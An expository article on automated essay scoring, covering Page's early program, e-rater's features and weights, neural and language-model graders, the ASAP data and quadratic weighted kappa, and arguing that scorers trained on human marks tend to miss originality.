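# Automated essay scoring and originality: what machine graders can and cannot reward

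## How an essay-scoring system is built and checked

Automated essay scoring uses software to give an essay the mark a human grader would give it. Testing organizations adopted it because marking by hand is slow and expensive. The Educational Testing Service, the American organization behind the GRE and TOEFL, began scoring essays by computer in 1999 (Attali and Burstein, 2006, *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*). Critics have objected from the start that such software rewards tidy, conventional essays and overlooks original ideas or a distinctive voice. How far they are right depends on how the software analyzes the text, which differs a good deal between systems.

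An essay task is the question or topic that students write about. Testing specialists call it a "prompt", a word that now also means the instructions a user gives to a language model. A rubric is the written rules for what each mark requires. A holistic score is one mark for the whole essay, while a trait score is a mark for a single quality, such as organization.

### Page's program, and trins and proxes

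Ellis Page, an educational researcher at the University of Connecticut, started Project Essay Grade in December 1964 and published a first account in 1966. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, give its main result: a program using 32 features of 276 high-school essays reached a multiple correlation of 0.65 with the average human mark. (A multiple correlation measures how closely the best weighted combination of several measurements tracks a target; 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.)

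A year later, Page (1967) described the method in more detail in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and an IBM 7040 computer measured 30 features of each, including the number of words, commas, spelling errors and prepositions, and whether it had a title. A standard regression program then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgments from these features, with a multiple correlation of 0.71. As a test, Page took weights from one set of 138 essays, applied them to 138 essays by other students, and printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the computer, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations range from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer's do not stand out from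 the teachers'.

Page coined the word *trin* for an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as aptness of word choice, and *prox* for something a computer can measure that approximates the trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Both terms appear in the 1967 paper, though later writers often credit them to a 1995 article by Page and Nancy Petersen. The program measured only proxes. Page was open about designing it to simulate the human mark "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced".

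The proxes that correlated best with the teachers' judgments were the variation in word length (0.53) and the average word length (0.51). This makes sense because students with large vocabularies tend to write better essays and use longer words. But a student who finds exactly the right short word gets no credit for it, because these proxes measure only word length and not the trin, which is good word choice.

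### From marked essays to a working scorer

Most systems since then have been built the same way. The developers collect essays on a task and have people mark them. According to Attali and Burstein, they typically use a few hundred essays and as many graders as they can get. They fit a model to those marks, then test it on essays they did not use to fit it.

The last step matters because a model with many adjustable weights will find patterns that exist only by luck in the essays it was trained on. Page reported a second, "shrunken" set of correlations to allow for this. Developers now usually divide the data instead. Taghipour and Ng (2016), in *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring*, trained on 60% of their essays, used another 20% to choose among versions of the model, and measured performance on the remaining 20%, repeating this five times with different divisions. Even so, the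 unseen essays usually come from the same task as the training essays. When developers apply a scorer to a new task, its performance often falls considerably, as Li and Ng (2024) point out in *Automated Essay Scoring*, and somebody has to mark new essays and train it again.

Whoever runs the system must also decide which essays a person should still read. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe filters that flag abnormal responses, such as an essay that repeats one paragraph many times. Some examinations have a human mark every essay. On the GMAT, the business-school entrance test, the software served as a second rater alongside a human. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani also suggest that a system able to detect signs of originality could send those essays to a human rater. This would be sensible even if the system detected originality only weakly, but it would have to detect it to some degree.

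### Four ways of turning text into a mark

A **feature-based scorer** is the direct descendant of Page's program. It computes chosen measurements $x_1, \dots, x_k$ of the essay and combines them in a weighted sum:

$$\text{mark} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

The weights $b$ normally come from regression on human marks. In Page's formula, with everything on a standardized scale, essay length had a weight of 0.32 and spelling errors had a weight of −0.13. An essay one standard deviation longer than another, but equal on all the other counts, therefore had a predicted mark about a third of a standard deviation higher. E-rater, the Educational Testing Service's system, is of this type, though its second version also let experts set the weights by judgment. Anyone who has the formula can work out why an essay got its mark, which is possible with few other systems.

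Some scorers use **latent semantic analysis**, which represents each word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. The method records which words occur in which passages of a large body of text, then compresses that record mathematically to produce the vectors. Words that affect the meaning of passages in similar ways get similar vectors. An essay's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two essay vectors measures how similar the essays are in content. In *Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis*, Landauer, Foltz and Laham (1998) describe a program that grades a new essay by finding the few marked essays closest to it and averaging their marks, weighted by similarity. If the three nearest essays have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and marks of 4, 3 and 3, the new essay gets (3.6 + 2.4 + 2.1) / 2.4, or about 3.4. An essay unlike any of the marked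 ones still gets the weighted average of the nearest essays' marks.

A sum ignores word order, so "the price of cloth will go up and the cost of plastics down" has the same vector when "cloth" and "plastics" are swapped. Landauer (2003), in *Pasteur's Quadrant, Computational Linguistics, LSA, Education*, gives that sentence as one the method cannot handle, but estimates that ignoring order loses little information. In a sentence of 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, word choice can carry at most 332 bits of information and word order at most 61, so word choice accounts for about 84%. The calculation treats every combination of words as equally likely, and it does not show whether graders care more about the other 16%. Working systems add other measures, including some of word order. Some variants need no marked essays, such as one that scores an essay by its similarity to an expert's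 model answer.

With a **neural scorer**, nobody chooses the measurements. Taghipour and Ng's network is a fairly simple early example. It replaces each word with a vector of 50 numbers, then processes the essay one word at a time, combining each new word with a running summary of what came before. It averages these summaries into a single vector of 300 numbers, and a final layer turns that vector into a value between 0 and 1, which the program rescales to the task's range of marks. Before training, the network gives nearly every essay the average mark. Training adjusts all of its numbers to shrink the average squared gap between its marks and the human ones. It is hard to establish afterwards what the 300 numbers stand for. The vocabulary held only the 4,000 most frequent words in the training essays, and a single placeholder replaced every other word, so the network processed a rare, exact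 word in the same way as an unusual misspelling.

Later neural scorers start from models such as BERT, which have already learned a good deal about language from large collections of unmarked text, and developers train them further on marked essays. In a **prompted language model grader**, by contrast, a general model such as GPT or Claude receives the essay and instructions, usually a rubric, and writes a mark in its reply, with no further training. Researchers call this "zero-shot" grading when the instructions include no marked essays, and "few-shot" when they include a handful as examples. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of Estonian examinations, the researchers submitted each essay nine times, once for each category of the rubric, and told the model to explain its reasoning before it gave a grade.

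People can use human marks to set up a zero-shot grader, even though the model itself sees no marked examples. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities in March 2026, without showing the models any examples. They first tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments and kept, for each model, the version whose marks came closest to the human ones. All three chosen versions included how often markers at the assignment's university awarded each grade, and the versions for Claude and Gemini left out the rubric.

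### The ASAP essays

Much of the research on all these systems uses essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity that funds education, sponsored in 2012. ASAP began in February with a demonstration in which eight vendors and a university team scored more than 16,000 essays (Education Week, 2012), and continued as an open competition on the website Kaggle. The competition's training data, 12,978 essays by American school students with their human marks, has been a standard test set since.

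| Task | Type of writing | Essays | Average length (words) | Range of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasive | 1,783 | 350 | 2–12 |
| 2 | Persuasive | 1,800 | 350 | 1–6 |
| 3 | Response to a source text | 1,726 | 150 | 0–3 |
| 4 | Response to a source text | 1,772 | 150 | 0–3 |
| 5 | Response to a source text | 1,805 | 150 | 0–4 |
| 6 | Response to a source text | 1,800 | 150 | 0–4 |
| 7 | Narrative | 1,569 | 250 | 0–30 |
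| 8 | Narrative | 723 | 650 | 0–60 |

More than half of these essays are responses of about 150 words to a source text, and they leave a student little room to be original. In the more open first task, students write a letter to a local newspaper about the effects of computers on people. Li and Ng reprint its rubric, which runs from 1 to 6. (The range in the table is 2 to 12 because it adds two graders' marks.) An essay earns a 3 if it takes a position with thin support, shows some organization and has few transitions. A 6 requires a "clear and thoughtful position", fully elaborated reasons, strong organization, sophisticated transitional language and a sense of audience. A scorer that learned to reproduce these marks perfectly would have learned to apply this rubric, which does not require an idea that other students did not have.

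The original ASAP data has only holistic scores for most tasks. *ASAP++* (2018) added scores for traits such as content, organization, word choice and sentence fluency, so scoring systems could be trained and tested on each trait. Only one annotator scored each essay, so there is no way to tell how closely a second would have agreed.

### Measuring agreement: quadratic weighted kappa

The competition judged its entrants by quadratic weighted kappa, and most studies since have done the same. Kappa compares two sets of marks for the same essays. It counts a large disagreement far more heavily than a small one, and it allows for the agreement that would arise by chance. For a scale with $N$ possible marks the definition is

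$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that the human marked $i$ and the machine marked $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if each grader kept their own overall distribution of marks but assigned the marks without regard to the essay. It equals the number of essays the human marked $i$ times the number the machine marked $j$, divided by the total number of essays.

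Take ten invented essays, marked from 1 to 4:

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine mark | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The divisor $(N-1)^2$, which is 9 here, appears above and below the line and cancels. What remains on top is the sum of the squared differences, 3, or 0.3 per essay. For the bottom, pair every human mark with every machine mark, 100 pairs in all, and average the squared differences. The human's two 1s, set against the machine's one 1, three 2s, five 3s and one 4, contribute 2 × (0 + 3 + 20 + 9) = 64. The 2s, 3s and 4s contribute 30, 24 and 52. The total is 170, or 1.7 per pair. Hence

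$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{0.3}{1.7} \approx 0.82$$

Kappa is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the observed mean squared difference to the mean squared difference expected by chance. Vaughn and Justice (2015) derive this identity in general in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*. A machine that gave all ten essays a 3 would match the human on three of them but have a kappa of 0, because its observed mean squared difference (1.3) would equal the one expected by chance. Kappa falls below 0 if two graders agree less than they would by chance.

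The chance term depends on how widely the marks are spread, which makes kappas from different data sets hard to compare. Suppose the human gives five 2s and five 3s, and the machine is off by one on three essays, raising two of the 2s and lowering one of the 3s. The observed error is 0.3, as before, and seven of the ten marks still match. But the chance error is now only 0.5, so kappa drops from 0.82 to 0.40. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) lists this sensitivity to the distribution and the scale among the measure's known limits for educational use. It also gives the conventional labels, under which 0.40 is "moderate" agreement and 0.82 is "almost perfect".

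Kappa is also an average over all the essays, so it can be high even when a machine misgrades the unusual ones. Suppose 1,000 essays have human marks in the same proportions as in the table, and a machine matches every mark except on ten unusual essays, which the human gave a 4 and the machine a 2. Its kappa is 0.98, and it would be the same if those ten were ordinary essays with the same marks.

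Many studies report a correlation instead. Correlation ignores constant differences in severity, so a machine that marked every essay one point too low would correlate perfectly with the human. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) preferred kappa for this reason when they brought together 65 studies of prompted graders in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*.

### Reliability, validity and originality

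Kappa between two graders is evidence of reliability, which is how far repeated or independent marking gives the same result. Human marking is not very reliable. Education Week (1995) cited Page and Petersen's figure of about 0.50 or 0.60 for the correlation between two judges of an essay, and Corsi and colleagues quote a range of 0.47 to 0.93 for first and second markers on compulsory psychology courses in Britain. A fixed formula is trivially more consistent, since it always gives the same text the same mark, but prompted models can give the same essay different scores on different runs.

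A valid score measures the skill that the test's designers set out to measure and supports the use that people make of it. Attali and Burstein, who built e-rater, explain that agreement with human graders cannot establish validity by itself, because a program that looked only at an essay's length would agree with human graders almost as well as they agree with each other, and nobody would accept it as a judge of writing. They also wanted evidence that scores relate as they should to other measures of a student's writing, and that the scorer's inner workings make sense as an assessment of writing.

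A valid score for originality would have to measure how uncommon an essay's ideas, evidence or form are among essays on the same task. Nobody can judge this without some notion of what other students wrote. For instance, most letters about computers will say that computers help with homework and keep families in touch. A letter arguing that computers have made it harder to be bored, and that children need boredom, would be more original, though it might be a bad letter. Creativity also requires that the uncommon element work well. Voice is the sense of a particular writer addressing a reader, which a student can achieve while saying what everybody says.

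Human readers disagree about how much each quality of an essay should count. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe a 1961 study in which Paul Diederich and colleagues asked 53 readers from several professions to sort 300 student essays by merit, without giving them any criteria. The readers fell into five groups. One gave priority to what the researchers called "flavor", a combination of style, originality, interest and sincerity, while the others cared most about ideas, form, mechanics or wording.

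Page argued that a gifted, offbeat student would fare little worse with a computer than with an average human reader, because originality is subjective. In his 1966 test, 32 English teachers rated 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. Their pooled ratings were least reliable for creativity (0.72, against 0.85 for mechanics). The same 30 proxes predicted the creativity ratings with a correlation of 0.66 after shrinkage, about as well as they predicted mechanics. Page then applied the standard correction for unreliable ratings, dividing the correlation by the square root of their reliability. This raised it to 0.78, and he concluded that the difficulty with creativity lay in the human judges.

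The more creative students in Connecticut may also have written longer essays with longer words, or teachers grading a pile of essays may have mistaken fluency for creativity. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. In either case, the program had no access to the ideas. If a student had replaced an unusual argument with a common one, using words of the same length and familiarity and the same punctuation, all 30 counts would have stayed the same.

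## What the scoring formula of an established system counts

Page was open about using his 30 counts simply to predict marks. Forty years later, the designers of e-rater V.2 wanted a short list of features that a writing teacher would recognize. Attali and Burstein published that list and its weights in 2006, so anyone can check what the system counted. Other vendors disclosed much less. IntelliMetric, a commercial rival, used hundreds of features that its makers did not publish. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) has changed e-rater since then, so the 2006 formula describes an earlier version.

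The first version of e-rater computed more than 60 features and used a statistical procedure to select the most useful ones for each essay task, so the features that counted could differ between topics. Version 2 used the same ten features for every task. It standardized each feature, took a weighted average, and rescaled the result so that the scores had the same mean and spread as a human grader's.

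### The ten features

Four features are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics (punctuation and the like) and style. The program detected grammar errors partly by rarity. Its developers had it count pairs of adjacent words in a large body of edited text, and it flagged pairs in a student's essay that were much less common than those counts would predict. Style "errors" included overused words, passive sentences, and very long or very short sentences. For each category the formula used

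$$x = \log\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{\text{words}}$$

Most essays have few errors and a handful have many, so taking the logarithm makes the distribution less skewed. Adding 1 to the error count avoids taking the logarithm of zero. It also gives a flawless 400-word essay (1/400) a better grammar value than a flawless 200-word essay (1/200).

**Organization** depends on a second program, which ETS trained on essays in which people had labeled the introductory material, thesis, main ideas, supporting ideas and conclusion. The feature compares the labels in a new essay with a five-paragraph template of eight elements: an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. The value falls as more elements are missing, but a fourth or fifth main point does not raise it.

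**Development** is the average length of these elements. Two more features are vocabulary level, estimated from a published index of word frequency, and average word length, which Page had also used.

The last two features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays on the same task that people have already marked. The program pools the marked essays into six categories, one for each mark from 1 to 6, and gives every word $i$ in a category the weight

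$$W_i = \frac{F_i}{F_{\max}}\,\log\frac{N}{N_i}$$

where $F_i$ is how often the word occurs in the category, $F_{\max}$ is the count for the category's most frequent word, $N$ is the number of marked essays and $N_i$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every essay gets a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The program weights the words of the new essay in the same way and calculates the cosine between the new essay and each category. One feature is the mark of the category with the highest cosine. The other is the cosine with the top category.

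Attali and Burstein expected good essays to use similar words. The part of the formula based on this expectation is the only one that measures how common an essay's content is among essays on the same task, and it rewards similarity to the best of them.

Attali and Burstein found the weights by fitting the formula to human marks in ten sets of essays: one for each school grade from 6 to 12, two from the GMAT and one from the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. Organization and development generally had the largest weights. Organization averaged over a quarter of the total (33% in grade 7 and 22% on the TOEFL), and development averaged between 15% and 20%. The two task-specific vocabulary features together averaged 15%. The weight on resemblance to the top essays ranged from 13% on one GMAT task to zero in grades 7, 11 and 12. When they left out both vocabulary features, the formula's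 marks agreed with those of human graders about as well as before.

### A five-paragraph essay and a story

Suppose a task asks whether computers have made people's lives better, and two students each write 400 words. One argues that computers help with homework, keep families in touch and create jobs. He gives an example of each and adds an introduction and a conclusion. The other writes about her grandmother, who wrote to a brother in Manila every month for thirty years. The family then set up daily video calls, and within a year the siblings had nothing left to tell each other. She ends with a drawer of unused stamps and leaves the reader to infer that easy contact can be worth less.

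Assume that the labeling program finds an introduction, one main point, one supporting idea and a conclusion in her story.

| Feature | Average weight | Five-paragraph essay | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics | Under 10% each | Few errors | Few errors, unless the grandmother's broken English counts as some |
| Style | Under 10% | Few problems | Deliberate repetition and very short sentences count against it |
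| Organization | Over 25% | All eight elements | Four of the eight |
| Development | 15–20% | 50 words per element | 100 words per element |
| Vocabulary level, word length | Under 10% each | "communication", "opportunities" | "stamp", "drawer", "kitchen" |
| Task-specific vocabulary (two features) | 15% together | Close to the top essays | Far from all six categories |

The story loses most on organization. Human marks in the 2006 data had a standard deviation of 1.31 on the six-point scale, so scoring one standard deviation lower on organization takes off at least a third of a mark. Development makes up for some of this, but only because four elements in 400 words are longer on average than eight.

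The vocabulary features work against her because her subject is unusual. If 300 of 600 marked essays contain "homework" and two contain "Manila", the natural logarithm in the formula is 0.7 for "homework" and 5.7 for "Manila". If she uses "Manila" half as often as her most frequent word, its weight in her essay is 2.85. In the top category, where "Manila" might occur once and the most frequent word 180 times, its weight is 0.03. One of the most heavily weighted words in her essay therefore has almost no weight in the essays that the program compares hers with, which lowers the cosine.

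Her score could still benefit from clean sentences, which keep the error rates down, and from an exact, uncommon word, which raises the vocabulary level. But no feature depends on whether the story supports her point or whether the point is new. A human grader with a strict rubric might also mark her down for leaving her position implicit, but would have to follow the argument to do so. The other student's reasons could likewise be stale or false without affecting his mark, which is also why some nonsense essays score well on features like these.

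### Weights from statistics and weights from experts

The weights, at least, are easy to change. *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007) examined what would happen if writing experts chose them. The study used essays that 1,255 eighth-graders had typed for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of school achievement. Each student wrote one informative and one persuasive essay. The scorer was a twelve-feature version of e-rater, which added total word count and a measure of word repetition.

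Two committees, each with five members drawn from teachers, state education staff and academics, weighted the program's five groups of features out of 100. They did this once knowing only what each group was meant to represent, and again after learning how the program measured it. Committee A also saw the statistical weights before making its final choice, and committee B did not. These are the average weights for the informative essay:

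| Group of features | Statistical | A, initial | A, final | B, initial | B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style | 43 | 13 | 25 | 16 | 23 |
| Organization and development | 14 | 37 | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| Task-specific vocabulary | 6 | 28 | 19 | 35 | 40 |
| Word complexity | 8 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| Essay length | 30 | 11 | 19 | 4 | 2 |

(Regression produced the statistical weights except the one for length, which ETS commonly fixed at 30%.)

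The statistical weight for organization and development is far below the 40% or more that these features had in the ten-feature version. A likely reason is that the number of elements times their average length is roughly the number of words, so once length had a large weight of its own, the other two features added little to the prediction. A feature's weight therefore depends on what else is in the formula and is a poor guide to how much graders care about the quality the feature is named after.

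The experts initially wanted about two-thirds of the mark to depend on organization, development and content. After they learned how the program measured organization and development, both committees cut that share. They objected that the program accepted only the five-paragraph model, and found that it largely missed style, including personal voice, extended metaphor, purposeful repetition and unconventional organization. Some members gave higher weights to features they disliked less to limit the effect of those they disliked more, so the final weights do not fully reflect what the experts valued.

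Committee A's weights hardly changed the results. On the informative essay, marks calculated with them correlated at 0.66 with a human grader's, compared with 0.67 for the statistical weights. Committee B's weights reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.59 on the informative essay and from 0.72 to 0.68 on the persuasive essay.

A lower correlation might have been acceptable if the new marks were better. To check, Ben-Simon and Bennett picked the 60 essays on each task for which the marks from a committee's weights differed most from the human marks, by two to four points. They sent these to the committee with both marks unlabeled and asked the members to choose one or give their own. On the informative essay, committee B's chosen marks correlated 0.80 with the human grader's and only 0.28 with those from its own weights. In most cases the members gave content or organization as the reason.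 When they sided with the human, they often complained that the student had merely restated the question, in essays the program had marked higher than the human had.

Committee B had put 40% of the weight on "content", but the program measured content by overlap in vocabulary, which a student can achieve by restating the question. Giving vocabulary overlap more weight did not make it a better measure of content. A writing teacher who tried to reward originality by adjusting e-rater's weights would have the same problem, because none of its twelve features measures originality.

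The experts criticized the official rubrics too. The rubrics also left out style and awareness of an audience, and the experts thought they paid too little attention to the quality of ideas. A human grader who followed the rubrics faithfully would have had little reason to reward a distinctive voice.

### The designers' case

Attali and Burstein designed the organization feature for persuasive and informative essays, which they thought usually need a thesis, several main and supporting ideas, and a conclusion. They never presented the five-paragraph template as a theory of good writing, and they called it only one possible use of the labels. A teacher who wanted a different structure could in principle have had ETS count the elements differently. Attali and Burstein also acknowledged that the ten features did not cover every important aspect of writing.

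They mainly argued that a small, fixed set of features is more valid than a large, shifting one. Under the older method, a feature could raise the mark on one task and lower it on another with the same rubric. With ten features that correspond to recognizable parts of a rubric, such as grammar, organization and word choice, the same standard applies to every task, and people can inspect and debate it. GRE test developers chose the weights themselves and built a model for one task from just five sample essays.

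This is an advantage, and Ben-Simon and Bennett's experts could make such specific objections only because they knew what the program measured. But a feature can match a rubric only loosely. The rubric for the letter about computers asks for strong organization, which a writer can achieve in four paragraphs or nine, or in a single story. The template covers one way of meeting that requirement. It may work well enough for a short, timed essay by a student who has learned to write in five paragraphs, but it is least suitable for students who depart from that form on purpose.

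### Changes since 2006

ETS still offers e-rater but later changed how it defines organization. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes organization as the logarithm of the number of elements, and development as the logarithm of their average length. This definition does not cap the count at three main points. If the elements cover the whole text, the two logarithms add up to the logarithm of the essay's length. For essays by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they averaged 2.457 and 3.794, which together correspond to about 519 words, close to the 500 or so that the researchers had requested. If the formula gave both logarithms the same weight, dividing an essay into more elements would not change its score. The story about the grandmother would then lose no marks for having four elements where the other essay has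 eight. The effect in practice depends on weights that ETS does not give in its public description of e-rater.

ETS's description of the engine, *e-rater® Scoring Engine*, lists much the same features as in 2006, plus one that rewards idiomatic phrasing. It recommends the engine for essays scored on "writing quality rather than correctness of claims" and mentions continuing research into assessing the structure of an argument and the creative use of language, which implies that the engine does not yet do either well. In June 2026, ETS's director of research, Hao (2026), wrote in *AI-assisted Writing* that in tasks focused on argument and reasoning, features such as grammar and organization are often indirect indicators of deeper quality. Hao wants future systems to put more weight on evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis.

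As of 2016, e-rater still combined its features using linear regression, according to *Building e‐rater® Scoring Models Using Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, Fife and colleagues, 2016). Chen and colleagues found that support vector machines, a more flexible technique, improved agreement with human graders at the ends of the scale. A flexible technique can combine features in ways that the weighted sum in linear regression cannot, but it still scores essays using only those features.

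ETS now discloses less about how it scores the TOEFL. Its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026) says that a "proprietary AI scoring engine" trained on human ratings scores the new writing tasks, but does not give the engine's features or weights.

### Scorers without a formula

E-rater's list of features shows some of what the system leaves out. A neural scorer has no such list. It could in principle learn to base its scores on the order of an argument or the aptness of a comparison. It could also learn to favor the five-paragraph template if the human graders favored it, and publishing all of the network's numbers would not show which had happened. According to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026), software that detects AI-written essays involves the same trade-off, since people can inspect the features of one kind of detector,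 while neural detectors are slightly more accurate but largely black boxes.

The rubric given to a prompted language model tells it how to grade but, unlike a published scoring formula, does not determine how much a tidy structure or an odd idea will affect the mark. Claude and Gemini marked the British psychology assignments without a rubric, so nobody had written down the standard they applied. A model's explanation of its mark is not conclusive, because the model can give a plausible reason that had little effect on the mark. Researchers have to infer what such a grader rewards from the marks it gives, for instance by changing one quality of an essay while holding the rest constant.

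## Why predicting human scores leaves little room for originality

E-rater has no feature that measures originality, though a neural scorer could in principle learn to detect it. A more general argument is that any system trained to reproduce human marks will do badly on original essays. It combines four independent claims: a trained scorer gives an unusual essay the average mark of the essays it resembles; mistakes on rare essays hardly affect measured agreement with human markers; human marks are noisy; and an essay is original only in relation to other essays. Some of these claims do not apply to prompted language models.

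### Averaging essays that look alike

Most trained scoring models minimize squared error, the average squared gap between machine and human marks. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) points out that this means estimating a conditional expectation. The mark that minimizes the error for an essay is the average human mark of all the essays the model cannot distinguish from it.

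Suppose human graders gave half of a group of unusual essays a 6 and the other half a 2, and the model cannot tell the two halves apart. It has to give them all the same mark $m$, and its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(6-m)^2+\tfrac12(2-m)^2=(m-4)^2+4$$

This is smallest when $m$ is 4, so every essay in the group gets a 4, even though no human gave any of them that mark.

The good unusual essays lose two points and the bad ones gain two, so unusual essays lose nothing on average. But the marks no longer show whether an uncommon idea works. A student who could write either a risky essay worth a 6 or a conventional one worth a 5 would score higher with the conventional one.

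Which essays look alike to a model depends on what it can detect. A model can predict marks on short timed essays fairly well without detecting much, according to *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* by Perelman, a critic of automated scoring at MIT. Perelman compared several sets of essays and found that length accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in human marks when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours.

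Averaging also narrows the range of marks. Attali and Burstein explain that regression produces marks that vary less than the human marks it predicts, so they rescaled e-rater's marks. Rescaling does not help unusual essays. In their data the mean human mark was 3.67. If the model's marks correlated at 0.7 with the human ones, rescaling would raise every 4 to about 4.1, whether the essay deserved a 6 or a 2.

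A scorer trained as a classifier picks the most likely mark instead of the average, but it still has to give the same mark to essays it cannot distinguish. The most accurate classifier in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) had trouble assigning marks at the ends of the scale (1, 2, 5 and 6). Giving the rarer marks more weight in training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. An essay with an extreme mark isn't necessarily unusual, but a scorer that rarely gives a 6 cannot often reward an unusual essay with one.

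### Rare essays and the agreement figure

Developers would notice these mistakes if they lowered kappa much. If the human and machine marks have the same mean and each has a variance of 1, the mean squared error expected by chance is 1 + 1 = 2, and the formula for kappa becomes

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{2}$$

A scorer with a mean squared error of 0.5 therefore has a kappa of 0.75. If it misjudged 1% of the essays by two points and kept the same error on the rest, its mean squared error would rise to 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.535. Kappa would drop only to about 0.73 if the variances stayed at 1.

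Two points is two standard deviations here, so the scorer's errors on the unusual essays are large, yet they lower kappa by less than 0.02. The scorer could make up the loss by reducing its error on the ordinary essays by 7%. A typical test would not detect the drop. If a task has 1,800 essays and the developers test on a fifth of them, the test set has 360 essays, of which three or four are unusual. With a test set of that size, an agreement figure of 0.75 has a sampling error of about 0.02.

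The result depends on unusual essays being rare. If the scorer misjudged 10% of the essays by two points, kappa would fall below 0.6, and most developers would notice.

Researchers disagree about how well kappa handles uneven data. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) defends it as less sensitive than simpler measures to the surplus of middling marks in most essay collections. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed used real and synthetic data to show that it can be unstable or misleading when marks are unbalanced or the data set is small. But even a measure that handled uneven marks perfectly would not show how a scorer treats unusual essays. Researchers would need to identify those essays and calculate the scorer's error on them separately.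 Li and Ng recommend similar error analysis, such as checking whether a new model does better on the rarer marks.

Kappa also does not distinguish consistent mistakes from random ones. *Beyond correlation* (2024) observes that human errors tend to be random while machine errors tend to be systematic, and that agreement statistics are not designed to detect systematic errors. If one human grader underrates an unusual essay, a second may well correct the score. A fixed formula that underrates one kind of essay will do so every time, even if its kappa is no lower than the human's.

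### Noisy marks and the limit on agreement

Human graders often disagree, which limits how closely any machine can match them. Testing specialists treat a grader's mark $X$ as a "true score" $T$ plus an error $\varepsilon$ specific to that grader and occasion. The true score is the average mark that a large population of graders would give the essay. The mark's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true scores, $\rho = \sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$.

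Let $P$ be any prediction made from the text of the essay. The text gives no information about the grader's error, so $P$ does not correlate with $\varepsilon$, and

$$\operatorname{cor}(P,X)=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(P,T+\varepsilon)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_X}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(P,T)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_T}\cdot\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X}=\operatorname{cor}(P,T)\,\sqrt{\rho}\;\le\;\sqrt{\rho}$$

The correlation between a machine's scores and a single grader's marks cannot exceed the square root of the reliability of those marks. If the reliability is 0.5, two graders' marks correlate at 0.5, and a perfect predictor of the true score correlates at 0.71 with either grader's marks. A machine can therefore match a grader better than a second grader does. Attali and Burstein were mistaken when they wrote that no measure could.

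The limit is higher when the target is the average of two marks, because averaging cancels some of the error. For the ASAP letters about computers, Uto calculates that a perfect scorer would have a kappa of about 0.915 with the graders' combined marks, although the graders' kappa with each other was 0.72.

Creativity ratings are less reliable than most, which lowers the limit on how closely any grader can predict them. In Page's 1966 test, the pooled ratings of eight teachers had reliabilities of 0.72 for creativity and 0.85 for mechanics. By the standard formula for averaged marks, a single teacher's ratings would have reliabilities of about 0.24 and 0.41. Even a flawless judge's scores would therefore correlate with one teacher's at only about 0.49 for creativity and 0.64 for mechanics.

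Original essays are too few for the noise in their marks to average out, although that noise does not favor conventional essays. Suppose 12 of 600 training essays are original, graders give them half a mark extra on average, and other influences scatter the marks with a standard deviation of 1. The average mark of those 12 has a standard error of 1/√12, or 0.29, so the half-mark bonus is less than two standard errors. A model that searches thousands of possible patterns will find many accidental ones that look just as strong.

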